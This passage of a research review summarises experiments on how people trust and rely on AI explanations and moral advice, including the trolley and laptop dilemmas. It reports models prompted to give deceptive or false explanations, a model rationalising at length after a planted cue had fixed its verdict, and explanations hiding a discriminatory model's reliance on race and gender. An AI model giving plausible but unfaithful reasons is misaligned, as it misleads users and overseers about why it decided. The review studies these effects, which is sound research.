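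People who trust their own judgement may be hard to persuade with any explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants read the lyrics and could hear 20 seconds of each song before seeing the predictions of a simulated AI that was right half the time. Some also saw reasons that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. With or without these reasons, participants switched to the AI's answer only about 8% of the time when it differed from theirs. Those shown the made-up reasons reported slightly more trust, but only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and no difference between the groups was significant.

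In this study, some explanations praised the singer's delivery. Participants had learned that the AI had access only to the artist, the country and the lyrics, but none of them remarked on the discrepancy. Most people who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible, even though few had changed their answers.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people accept a model's answers more often when a second model has written reasons for them. High-school graduates, in groups of 25, judged whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered difficult science and mathematics problems. They accepted 57.3% of its answers when they saw no explanation, 64.5% when they saw R1's own chain of thought, and 66.0% when they saw a case for the answer written by a second model, DeepSeek V3. V3's text was about as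 persuasive as R1's own reasoning, even though V3 wrote it after R1 had answered and it could not have produced the answer.

Palod and colleagues did not test whether R1's reasoning was faithful, and the two kinds of text also differed in style, so their study does not cleanly compare real reasons with invented ones. A rationale written after the fact can still contain good arguments. V3's explanations raised acceptance of right answers from 60.9% to 75.0%, and participants became slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

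### True details about a discriminatory model

An explanation can also mislead without saying anything false. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model to predict who would pass the American bar exam, which lawyers must take to practise. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates in the data had passed, this rule was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for predicting that everyone would pass.

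The researchers recruited participants online, and 83 remained after an attention check. Each participant judged whether eight candidates would pass. The 28 people in the baseline group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and basic information about the model's origin, including that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed it. Another 27 also saw accuracy statistics. The last 28 saw all of this plus short profiles of three similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's.

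Everything on the screen was correct, but Correll and colleagues had chosen it to hide how the model worked. They showed the similar candidates' actual exam results and not the model's predictions, because the predictions would have made its rule easier to spot. They displayed every feature in the data, which suggested that the model had used grades and class rank, although it had used only race and gender. They also left out the measures that would have revealed this. The effect resembles the nurse example from Matton and colleagues, in which the explanations never mentioned gender.

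People who saw the most detail agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also followed 89.3% of its wrong predictions, compared with 75.3%. Their average trust score was 25.3, against 16.8 in the baseline group, and they were more satisfied with the explanation. Accuracy statistics alone did not significantly raise trust.

The effect on perceived fairness was narrower. On a seven-point scale, the baseline group rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9, and both groups with more information rated it at 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the baseline group raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Only three people in the study showed even a partial understanding of what the model relied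 on.

The experiment cannot show how much of this came from the details being irrelevant and how much from there being so many of them. Testing that would require another group who saw just as much information, but all of it relevant. It would also have been useful to show some people the faithful explanation, a single sentence that would probably have ended most participants' trust in the model.

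### Arguments for false claims

The largest of these experiments varied whether explanations were true. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports on 589 people who each rated 20 news headlines. They rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI and could then change their rating. About half saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while the rest also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. The feedback was wrong about half the time.

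A wrong label on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. In both cases, the explanation's added effect was a little under half the size of the label's.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison. Part of the difference may arise because honest explanations often confirm what readers already think, which leaves less to change.

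Danry and colleagues also examined logical validity, meaning whether the label would have to be correct if the explanation were true. For example, if an AI defends a headline about a company's plan to expand by saying that the company is popular, the explanation may be true but doesn't establish that the plan exists. For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid, a difference about as large as the entire boost from adding an explanation. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference, so even invalid arguments led people to doubt them. However, each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the headlines with invalid arguments may also have differed in other ways.

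The team's earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing than Honest AI Systems* (2024), also covers a separate group who rated trivia, and one of its printed examples is wrong. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, when flight recorders are in fact orange. The main results do not depend on that item, but it suggests that the researchers' checks on the material were imperfect, which is a reason for caution.

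The experiment also has less to do with unfaithfulness than its title suggests. The researchers chose each label first and then had GPT-3 complete a sentence beginning "This is true because" or "This is false because", so even the honest explanations were justifications for a preset answer. The study varied whether reasons were given and whether they supported a true claim, but not whether they had produced the label.

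### When false explanations lower trust

In one experiment, people penalised false accounts of a model's reasoning, at least under some conditions. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu et al., 2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with help from AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggested headlines with various kinds of explanation. In some cases, the researchers had instructed the model to give a false explanation.

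When participants first rated each response separately, the type of explanation made no significant difference to how competent, useful or trustworthy they found the assistant (p = .60 for trust), and most agreed that they trusted it. When they then ranked groups of responses side by side, they placed the deliberately false explanations below ordinary ones, but above a response that gave no reasons and only assured the reader that the model had thought carefully. Some participants disliked that assurance, so this response may have ranked lower than a plain suggestion would have.

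Sharma and colleagues assumed that the models' ordinary explanations reflected their reasoning, but acknowledge that this may not be true. They compared a model's ordinary explanation with one it wrote when told to lie. Being told to lie may make a model's explanation less sensible, so participants could have ranked the false explanations lower because they were less plausible. They also measured only reported trust, so the experiment does not show whether anyone would have relied less on the suggestions.

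### What could reconcile the results

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different comparisons. Sharma and colleagues found that false explanations earned less trust than ordinary ones but more than an answer without reasons. The second finding agrees with Sadeghi and colleagues and Correll and colleagues, who had no group with a faithful explanation. An unfaithful explanation can therefore make a system seem less trustworthy than a faithful one would, but more trustworthy than no explanation would.

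Trust and reliance can also change independently. Papenmeier and colleagues found that, with the most accurate tweet classifier, participants trusted truthful and random highlights equally but behaved differently depending on which they saw.

Sadeghi and colleagues propose another account, which sorts experiments by whether the explanation is genuine and whether people can easily judge the answer. When people can judge the answer, they rely on their own assessment and the explanation matters little. When they cannot, they look for other signs of quality, such as a plausible explanation. This fits the results for people who reviewed tweets, who could see when a classifier was making mistakes, and for people who predicted strokes, who could not. It also agrees with the view that people check an AI's answer only when checking takes little effort. But Sadeghi and colleagues tested only misleading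 explanations for hard tasks, so their experiment does not establish the rest of the scheme. The results for Eurovision songs also fit the scheme only partly, because nobody could verify the answers during the task, yet people had opinions about the music and kept to them.

How the unfaithful text looks is probably just as important. Two models could write the same explanation, and it could be faithful for one and unfaithful for the other, but someone who reads it once couldn't tell which. Unfaithfulness can affect readers only if it leaves a trace, such as an odd choice of words, an argument that doesn't support its conclusion or a pattern across several answers. Random highlights and invalid arguments leave such traces, and a side-by-side ranking makes them easier to notice. The statistics about stroke patients left almost none. The bar-exam model's predictions did show a pattern, but fewer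 people mentioned race or gender when the screen showed more detail.

To test directly whether faithfulness matters to readers, researchers could start with a real verdict that they had already put through counterfactual tests. They could then write two equally plausible rationales, one that named the factors behind the verdict and one that did not, and show them to different groups over a series of related cases. The groups should not differ on the first case. If faithfulness matters, the group given faithful rationales should become better at predicting the system's later verdicts and at recognising when to reject them.

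## Why readers rarely notice that a rationale is flawed or unfaithful

Readers may miss a visible flaw in a rationale, but some unfaithful rationales have no visible flaw, so closer reading can't expose them. If the model had told the landlord that the tenant always paid on time, and two sentences later that the tenant owed two months' rent, a careful reader could have caught the contradiction. Each reply that the landlord actually received was coherent and relevant, and its only fault was that the reasons in it may not have produced the verdict. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations, which are patterns that happened to hold in its training data.

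### Errors planted in moral reasoning

People find planted errors quite well when they are told to look and the material is easy to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to short reasoning problems, some of which contained one planted mistake, such as a wrong sum. When the solution was plain step-by-step text, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in only 7.7% of sound solutions. Each person judged each format once, so these two rates together come from at most 50 judgements. Participants did worse with the most popular format, preferred by 26% of them, which set out a plan and then carried it out. They located 57.1% of the errors in that format and reported errors in 19.2% of sound solutions.

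Moral reasoning contains fewer calculations that readers can check. For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 American participants moral reasoning that sometimes contained a planted error. The 400 scenarios, each an image with a short description, came from a benchmark that labels them morally acceptable or unacceptable. Each participant saw one scenario with a chain of thought and a verdict, and the verdict matched the benchmark's label in half of the cases. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the chains of thought, and the researchers either left the reasoning intact or planted one error in it. They also varied the tone, which was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

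Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | Mean agreement | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission: an important step removed and the join smoothed over | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
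| Contradiction: a step rewritten to conflict with an earlier one | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination: a plausible detail added that neither image nor text supports | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The 15.5% rate of error reports on clean reasoning reflects false alarms and is the baseline for the other rows. Contradictions raised error reports by 53.5 percentage points above this baseline, hallucinations by 50.8 and omissions by 23.9, so readers clearly paid attention to content. Contradictions and hallucinations lowered agreement by 0.7 to 0.8 points and trust by about one point. Experiments on moral advice have also found that absurd reasons can backfire. Omissions lowered agreement by only 0.21 points and trust by 0.37.

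The experiment varied whether the reasons were complete, consistent and true, but not whether they were faithful. Its omissions come closest to unfaithfulness. In the nurse example from Matton and colleagues, the explanations left out gender, so their readers, like readers of the shortened chains, had to notice that something was missing. By contrast, readers could catch a contradiction by comparing two sentences, or a hallucination by looking for the detail in the picture.

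An omitted step is only partly like a hidden factor. Park and colleagues removed a step that the argument needed, which left a gap between the reasons and the verdict. An explanation that attributes a hiring choice to skill when it depended on gender has no such gap, because skill is a good reason to hire a nurse. Readers would therefore probably detect a hidden factor even less often than they detected these omissions. But some of the undetected omissions may have been harmless, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. People often leave obvious premises unstated, and a reader who fills one in has not necessarily been misled.

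Six models that can read images also missed many omissions when they checked the same material. They caught between 30% and 68% of them, and did better on contradictions and hallucinations. The results depended heavily on the prompt. A general question about errors caught 31% of omissions, while a prompt that defined the three kinds of error caught 79%, both with a false alarm rate of 20%. A prompt that asked specifically about missing premises caught 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. A checker can find an omission much more easily if it already knows what kind of thing might be missing. The landlord has no reason to suspect that the wording of the question mattered, and so has no reason to look for it.

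### Agreement with the verdict

In the same experiment, people who agreed with the verdict or trusted the system were less likely to report an error (correlations of −0.29 and −0.45, respectively). Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (+0.82). Participants who missed a planted error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, almost the same as for reasoning with no planted error. Those who reported the error gave average ratings of 3.30 and 1.99.

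Of the people shown an omission, 27.5% missed it and still rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for hallucinations. The paper's appendix gives 35% to 42% for omissions, so the exact rate is uncertain, but omissions have the highest rate in both sets of figures.

These correlations do not show the direction of causation. A reader may skim an argument because its conclusion is welcome, or may reject the conclusion after finding a hole in the argument. Question order may also have affected the ratings, since a participant who had just reported an error might give low ratings to be consistent. Being asked about errors also makes people look for them, so detection rates in ordinary reading are probably lower than these figures. Because each participant saw only one scenario, the study cannot show whether the same person checks welcome verdicts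 less carefully than unwelcome ones.

A comparison in the appendix gets further, because the researchers decided which verdict each participant saw.

| Reasoning shown | Reported an error when the verdict matched the benchmark | Reported an error when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

The benchmark's labels record what its annotators mostly thought, and participants tended to think the same. On clean reasoning, average agreement was 5.86 when the verdict matched the label and 2.54 when it went against it. So a verdict that readers were likely to reject led them to report more errors, but it hardly made them better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. After subtracting false alarms, omissions raised error reports by 27 points when the verdict matched and by 21 when it did not. The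 figures were 51 and 55 for contradictions, and 47 and 51 for hallucinations.

Most of the extra reports therefore seem to reflect a general readiness to say that something was wrong. This readiness can be reasonable. Valid reasoning from true premises cannot reach a false conclusion, so a reader who is sure the verdict is wrong has grounds to think the argument contains an error, even without finding it. But readers who like the verdict, or who consulted the model because they had no settled view, cannot make this inference.

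### Confident wording

A more confident tone made people less likely to report errors. They reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the reasoning was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Tone had no statistically significant effect on average agreement, which ranged from 3.70 to 3.85, or average trust, which ranged from 2.56 to 2.70.

The three percentages appear to include error-free reasoning as well as flawed reasoning, so part of the decline could be a drop in false alarms. But Park and colleagues found the largest effect on omissions, which suggests that confident wording also hid some real errors. They only swapped words such as "might" for words such as "clearly" and kept the length and content nearly constant, whereas a naturally confident answer may differ in many other ways.

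### Which sentences mattered to the model

A reader who caught every visible flaw would still not know which of the stated reasons the model had used. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested a small part of this problem, namely whether people could tell which earlier sentence in a chain of thought had influenced a later one.

The researchers took chains of thought that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, had written for 15 school arithmetic problems. They chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else and had the model write the target again with randomness switched off. If the new sentence meant something clearly different, the deleted sentence had influenced the original target. This method applies the counterfactual test to the model's own text instead of the user's question.

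Each test question showed a model's reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw the opening words of what the model wrote when the influential sentence was missing. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each, with extra pay for high scores. They were right 29.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. A technical background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference.

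Pooling people's judgements helped only a little, and readers can evidently share a clear but mistaken idea of how a text came about. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, and the most popular choice was right on 40% of those questions according to the body of the paper (the abstract gives 42%).

One of these questions was about the price of 16 glasses, with every second glass discounted. The model calculated a total of $64 and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" It wrote this because of its opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, it went straight on to state the total. Most participants thought the model's doubt depended on the sentence that calculated the discounted price.

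In that example, deleting the opening words changed whether the model paused to check itself at that point, but this does not show that they affected its answer. With randomness switched off, a trivial edit can also switch the model from one continuation to another that was almost equally likely. The test can also overlook information that the text repeats. In a problem about sheep in three cities, the most popular choice was the statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. Deleting it did not change the target, perhaps because the model had restated the fact just before.

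Accuracy also varied by model, from 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to 20.9% on Qwen3's. Levy and colleagues therefore give good evidence that people cannot tell how one sentence in a chain of thought led to another. Because every problem was arithmetic, their evidence is weaker on whether people could tell which consideration decided a moral verdict.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured influence on the final answer instead. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, let it continue 50 times from there and counted how often it arrived at its original answer:

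Importance of a step = P(original answer | text including the step) − P(original answer | text before the step)

In a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the set-up, and later that it might have misplaced point A. The two remarks read almost alike, but the first left the probability of the original answer unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

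Du and colleagues then trained language models to pick out the important steps in mathematical solutions from the text alone. Of the steps the models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important in solutions with wrong answers, but only 8% to 16% were in solutions with right answers. Because the measurements were noisy, even a perfect judge would have scored below 100%, but it could have reached about 72% on the solutions with right answers. The text itself seems to carry little information about which steps mattered, so inattention is probably not the only reason human readers did poorly.

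The researchers also ran a moral test, without human readers. They gave a small Qwen model 100 accounts of everyday conflicts in which an online community had strongly agreed that the narrator was in the wrong. The model sided with the narrator in 37% of them without a cue, and in 95% when a cue in the prompt suggested that the narrator was not in the wrong. With the cue, the share of responses with at least one important step fell from 58% to 15%. In most cases, the cue had nearly determined the verdict before the reasoning began.

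A step can score zero because the model would almost always have written something equivalent, so the other 85% of responses were not necessarily useless. The model was also tiny by current standards, and newer ones follow planted cues less often. Still, the result describes a model writing out its deliberation at length after the verdict is practically fixed, which a reader would find hard to recognise.

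### Plausibility as a guide

Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible, and they may take plausibility as a sign that it is faithful. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju warned in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) that plausible but unfaithful explanations lead people to trust models more than they should. Chen, Zhong and colleagues measured how much plausibility reveals about a model's behaviour in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023).

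The researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, with the explanation that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked about it, GPT-4 gave the opposite answer. The researchers scored each explanation by how often the model's answers to related questions matched what a reader would infer from it. They also had people rate how plausible the explanations were.

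The correlation between the two was about 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the statistic. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at nearly 0.4, so noise in the ratings cannot explain the result. The models tested are now old, and Mayne and colleagues have since found that newer models' explanations help other models predict their answers. But the information in an explanation helps a person only if they can extract it.

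In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to one yes–no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. Explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 5% of the possible improvement. Explanations helped more in a similar task by Mayne and colleagues, where models made the predictions, but the questions and the models being predicted were also different.

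Explanations helped participants predict GPT-4's answers most when they stated a rule that applied directly to the next question, but they sometimes made predictions worse. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant expected GPT-4 to call police work dangerous and abandoned a correct prediction. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic, because they make sense to the reader but do not determine what the model will say next.

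Palod and colleagues also asked participants how well each kind of text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants rated R1's own chain of thought and a summary of it lowest, and found the case that DeepSeek V3 had written afterwards more helpful. R1's reasoning may not have been faithful, but unlike V3's case, it came before the answer and could have shaped it. Readers who want to know how an AI reached a verdict may therefore prefer a tidy argument that another model wrote later.

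## Moral advice with reasons and without them

If readers cannot tell which of the stated reasons a model used, it matters how much those reasons affect them. An unfaithful rationale may mislead the landlord about why the model said "evict", but it will increase the landlord's reliance on that verdict only if the landlord would have relied less on the verdict alone. The two main experiments on moral advice suggest that people rely on a verdict about as much without reasons as with them. Both experiments varied whether reasons were present, and one also varied whether they made sense, but neither varied whether they were faithful.

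### Contradictory advice on the trolley problem

For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl first asked ChatGPT, in several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and opened a new conversation each time. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Since the question was essentially the same throughout, either the wording or chance must have changed the verdict. The arguments were probably unfaithful in much the same way as the landlord's, though the researchers did not test for that.

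A week later, US residents each read one of six such answers and then judged a trolley problem. Some learned that ChatGPT had written the advice, and others that it came from "a moral advisor". In both versions of the problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can hit a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge to his death. Most people approve of hitting the switch but not of pushing the stranger.

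The advice moved judgments in both versions. In the bridge version, 63% of people approved of the push after ChatGPT argued for it and 25% after it argued against it, a gap of 38 percentage points. When the same texts were attributed to a moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%, a gap of 55 points.

Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but only 67% thought the other participants would have. Each participant read randomly assigned advice, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand. Yet the judgments people said they would have made on their own still differed according to the advice they had read. Many had apparently adopted the adviser's view and mistaken it for their own.

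The gaps may be overestimates, because the analysis left out most of the participants. As planned, Krügel and colleagues kept only the 767 of 1,851 people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who skim or forget advice are presumably less affected by it, so the gap among everyone who saw the text was probably smaller.

### Taking the argument away

All of that advice came with an argument, which might have been what persuaded participants. To test this, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeated the bridge problem with the argument removed for some participants (*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 2025; journal version, *Justification optional*, 2026).

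The researchers took two of ChatGPT's answers from 2022, one for pushing the stranger and one against. Each had one sentence of clear advice and several sentences of argument. For the bare recommendation, they kept only the advice, unchanged. They again named either ChatGPT or a moral advisor as the source, creating eight conditions (two directions, with or without an argument, from two sources). The analysis covers the 1,269 people who correctly identified both the advisor and the advice.

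| Named source | Form of advice | Approved of pushing when advised to | Approved of pushing when advised not to | Opposite-advice gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | With argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | Bare recommendation | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | With argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | Bare recommendation | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Adding an argument narrowed the gap by 11 points for ChatGPT and 2 points for the moral advisor, so people followed the advice slightly less when it came with an argument. None of the differences between reasoned and bare advice, or between the two sources, was statistically significant.

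Participants noticed the arguments. After making their judgment, they rated the plausibility of the advice from 0 to 6, and advice with an argument scored higher than advice without one, averaging 3.95 against 3.29 for ChatGPT and 3.76 against 3.12 for the moral advisor. They gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the moral advisor (2.28 against 2.91). If plausibility or authority had driven people's judgments, advice with an argument should have moved them more than advice without one, and the moral advisor should have moved them more than ChatGPT.

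Krügel and colleagues suggest that people followed the advice first and found reasons for doing so later. Among participants who followed the advice, those advised by ChatGPT rated their adviser's authority lower than those advised by the moral advisor did. But they rated the advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 when it came with an argument), even though the text was identical. On this reading, people who could not justify their choice by the adviser's authority justified it by the quality of the argument instead.

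The ratings are weak evidence for that. People may instead have followed ChatGPT because they found its advice more plausible. The researchers reject this explanation on the grounds that it would require randomisation to have failed, but the name on the advice could have changed how plausible the text seemed even if randomisation worked. For instance, people may have expected little from a chatbot in early 2023 and been impressed by a sensible paragraph. The comparison also includes only people who followed the advice, and people who follow a chatbot may differ from those who follow a moral advisor.

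### Everyday dilemmas and absurd reasons

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used conflicts closer to ordinary life than whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, you have agreed to sell an old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. The altruistic version said that keeping the promise would strengthen the relationship and build trust, while the egoistic version described the online sale as a fair market opportunity and said the uncle would probably understand. All three studies recruited people in the UK, who answered on a 100-point scale from the egoistic option to the altruistic one.

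In the first study, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, others from Frederick Shields, a fictional philosopher with a PhD. People who read egoistic advice answered about 13 points closer to the egoistic end than people who read altruistic advice, and the supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to their answers. Participants still considered the philosopher more reliable than ChatGPT, and more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

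The second study tested whether a chatbot's record matters. Its 490 participants first gave their own view of a dilemma and then tried a system called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with special instructions. It gave half of them useful answers and the rest barely relevant advice, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to take up daily interpretive dance and put at least three kinds of potted plant in the office. Everyone then read the same sensible advice on the original dilemma, which appeared to come from AdviceAI, and gave their view again.

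On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the bad chatbot's advice at −33.4, compared with 38.0 for the good one. Yet the bad chatbot's final advice was just as persuasive. The effects of egoistic and altruistic advice differed by about 24 points with the good chatbot and 29 points with the bad one, a difference that was not significant.

The third study varied the reasons. All 663 participants used the helpful version of AdviceAI and then read a recommendation to take the egoistic option. One group read the same reasons as before. Another read no reasons, but a neutral restatement of the dilemma followed the recommendation, so the text was equally long. The last group read absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

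After a recommendation without reasons, people moved 6.9 points towards the egoistic option. Adding good reasons did not move people significantly further. When the reasons were absurd, people moved 6.9 points towards the altruistic option instead. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal before collecting the data, so it needs to be replicated.

Trust followed a different pattern from reliance. People rated AdviceAI as most trustworthy when it gave good reasons, less trustworthy when it gave only a recommendation, and least trustworthy when it gave absurd reasons. Their ratings of its quality and of their willingness to follow its advice followed the same order. Participants who read good reasons were also more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink their answer, although their answers had not changed significantly more. Reasons might therefore affect whether people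 come back for more advice, which an experiment with a single recommendation cannot measure.

### Why a bare recommendation might be enough

Krügel and colleagues explain their result by the unpleasantness of choosing between two bad options in a moral dilemma. On their account, advice offers an easy way out whether or not it comes with an argument, so people take it. The team did not measure distress or relief, though, and the journal version says only that advice "might" offer such an escape. The explanation also fits the laptop case poorly. Most people would not find that choice agonising, but advice still changed their answers. And if people simply wanted someone else to decide for them, absurd advice should have worked almost as well as sensible advice.

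Landes and colleagues propose instead that people check whether advice "seems good enough" by looking over the text for signs that something has gone wrong. If they see none, they move towards the recommendation because the adviser made it. If they see nonsense, they discount the advice. This would explain why good reasons and no reasons had similar effects while absurd reasons backfired. If people check each piece of advice separately, it would also explain why AdviceAI's earlier blunders did not count against it. The proposal also fits the experiment by Park and colleagues, in which the conspicuous planted errors lowered agreement most.

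If this account is right, a plausible but unfaithful rationale passes the check as easily as a faithful one. All the "good reasons" in these studies were unfaithful in one respect, because the researchers told GPT-4o which side to take before it wrote them.

Landes and colleagues call their participants' behavior *moral deference*, which means adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it rather than because one sees why it is right. Philosophers have several objections to moral deference, discussed in a later section. But the results do not establish that participants were deferring. A recommendation to sell the laptop for more money may lead a reader to think about what an extra $100 would buy, and that reader has then weighed a reason the adviser did not give. Participants mostly rejected the idea that the recommendation alone was grounds for changing their answer, although the 2023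 trolley experiment suggests that people are poor judges of what influenced them.

To test whether people simply defer to advice given without reasons, a study could ask them, right after the advice, which considerations they had thought about. If those who changed their minds could list new considerations, they were doing more than deferring.

### How firmly the results show that reasons add nothing

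In the third study by Landes and colleagues, the published averages imply that people who read good reasons moved about 10 points, compared with 6.9 for people who saw only the recommendation. The difference was not statistically significant, but it may still exist. A rough calculation from the reported statistics puts its 95% range between about −1 and 7 points, so good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect of the recommendation.

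The trolley experiment gives a narrower range. The same kind of calculation, averaged over ChatGPT and the moral advisor, puts the argument's effect on the opposite-advice gap between a reduction of 16 points and an increase of 3. The gaps were 43 to 59 points, so these arguments probably made the advice little or no more persuasive, and may even have weakened it. However, this analysis also dropped people after they had read the advice, and an argument could affect who remembers it, so the people left in each group may have differed.

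The dilemmas may also have been too simple for arguments to matter. Anyone who reads a trolley problem knows that one death would save five people, and that pushing the stranger means killing him. The laptop problem states both prices and the promise to the uncle. An adviser who spells out these considerations repeats what readers have just read. Even the version of the advice that gave no reasons mentioned again that the online offer was $100 higher, which is the main reason to accept it.

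On factual questions, by contrast, an explanation can tell the reader something new. That may be why explanations added to the effect of a bare label in Danry and colleagues' experiment with headlines. Moral questions can also depend on facts the reader does not know, such as how tenants usually fare after an eviction, and reasons might add more in those cases. Neither of the two main experiments included such a question.

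The quality of the arguments is another limit. ChatGPT wrote the trolley advice in December 2022, and the researchers described its arguments as well phrased but not particularly deep. They report that by the follow-up, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side. GPT-4o wrote the laptop advice in four sentences, without knowing anything about the reader. Current models can ask what troubles someone about a decision and respond to that worry. A fairer test of reasons would let one version of such a model argue its case and restrict another to repeating its recommendation.

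Finally, the follow-up trolley experiment had no group without advice. That does not affect the comparison between reasoned and bare recommendations, but it leaves unclear whether the advice for or against pushing the stranger had more effect. Most people already reject pushing him, so the advice against it may have changed few minds. In that case, nearly the whole gap would come from the advice in favour.

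A Japanese study modelled on the 2023 experiment did include such a group. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* reports that advice changed judgments about the switch, on which people without advice were split roughly in half, but, unlike in the 2023 experiment, had no effect on judgments about the bridge. The researchers suggest that Japanese participants may have been especially hard to persuade that pushing someone to his death is acceptable. Whatever the reason, a gap of more than 40 points on the bridge problem won't necessarily appear elsewhere.

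### Older readers and students

Later experiments have tested reasoned advice on other groups, though without comparing it to a recommendation without reasons. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan to judge the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem. Each participant then watched a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against their judgment, read the argument aloud and judged again. On the switch version, 32.3% changed sides, and on the bridge version, 36.9% did.

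| Group | Changed sides on the switch | Changed sides on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 19 to 28 | 23.2% | 32.1% |
| Aged 65 to 83 | 39.2% | 40.5% |

The difference between the age groups in how often people changed sides was not quite significant (p = .08), but older people shifted their ratings significantly further on the switch problem. On the bridge problem, older people who changed sides scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who did not. Age may not explain the differences between the groups, because 84% of the younger group had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older group.

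In both problems, people who had found the original judgment difficult were more likely to change sides, as the escape account would predict. General trust in AI did not predict who changed sides. The study had no group that answered twice without seeing a counterargument, so some of the reversals could be ordinary wavering. An experimenter also reminded each person of their answer before showing them an AI that disagreed with it, so some may have felt pressure to reconsider.

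Wolff's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, did include people who received no advice. In the first of its four studies, 1,168 people, mostly German students, made choices in nine short scenarios. Some were classic dilemmas about sacrificing lives, while others had little to do with morality, such as whether to take a train or a bus. The advice always came with a short explanation, either deontological (based on duties and rules) or utilitarian (based on the best overall outcome). Participants believed the advice came from an AI or a human expert.

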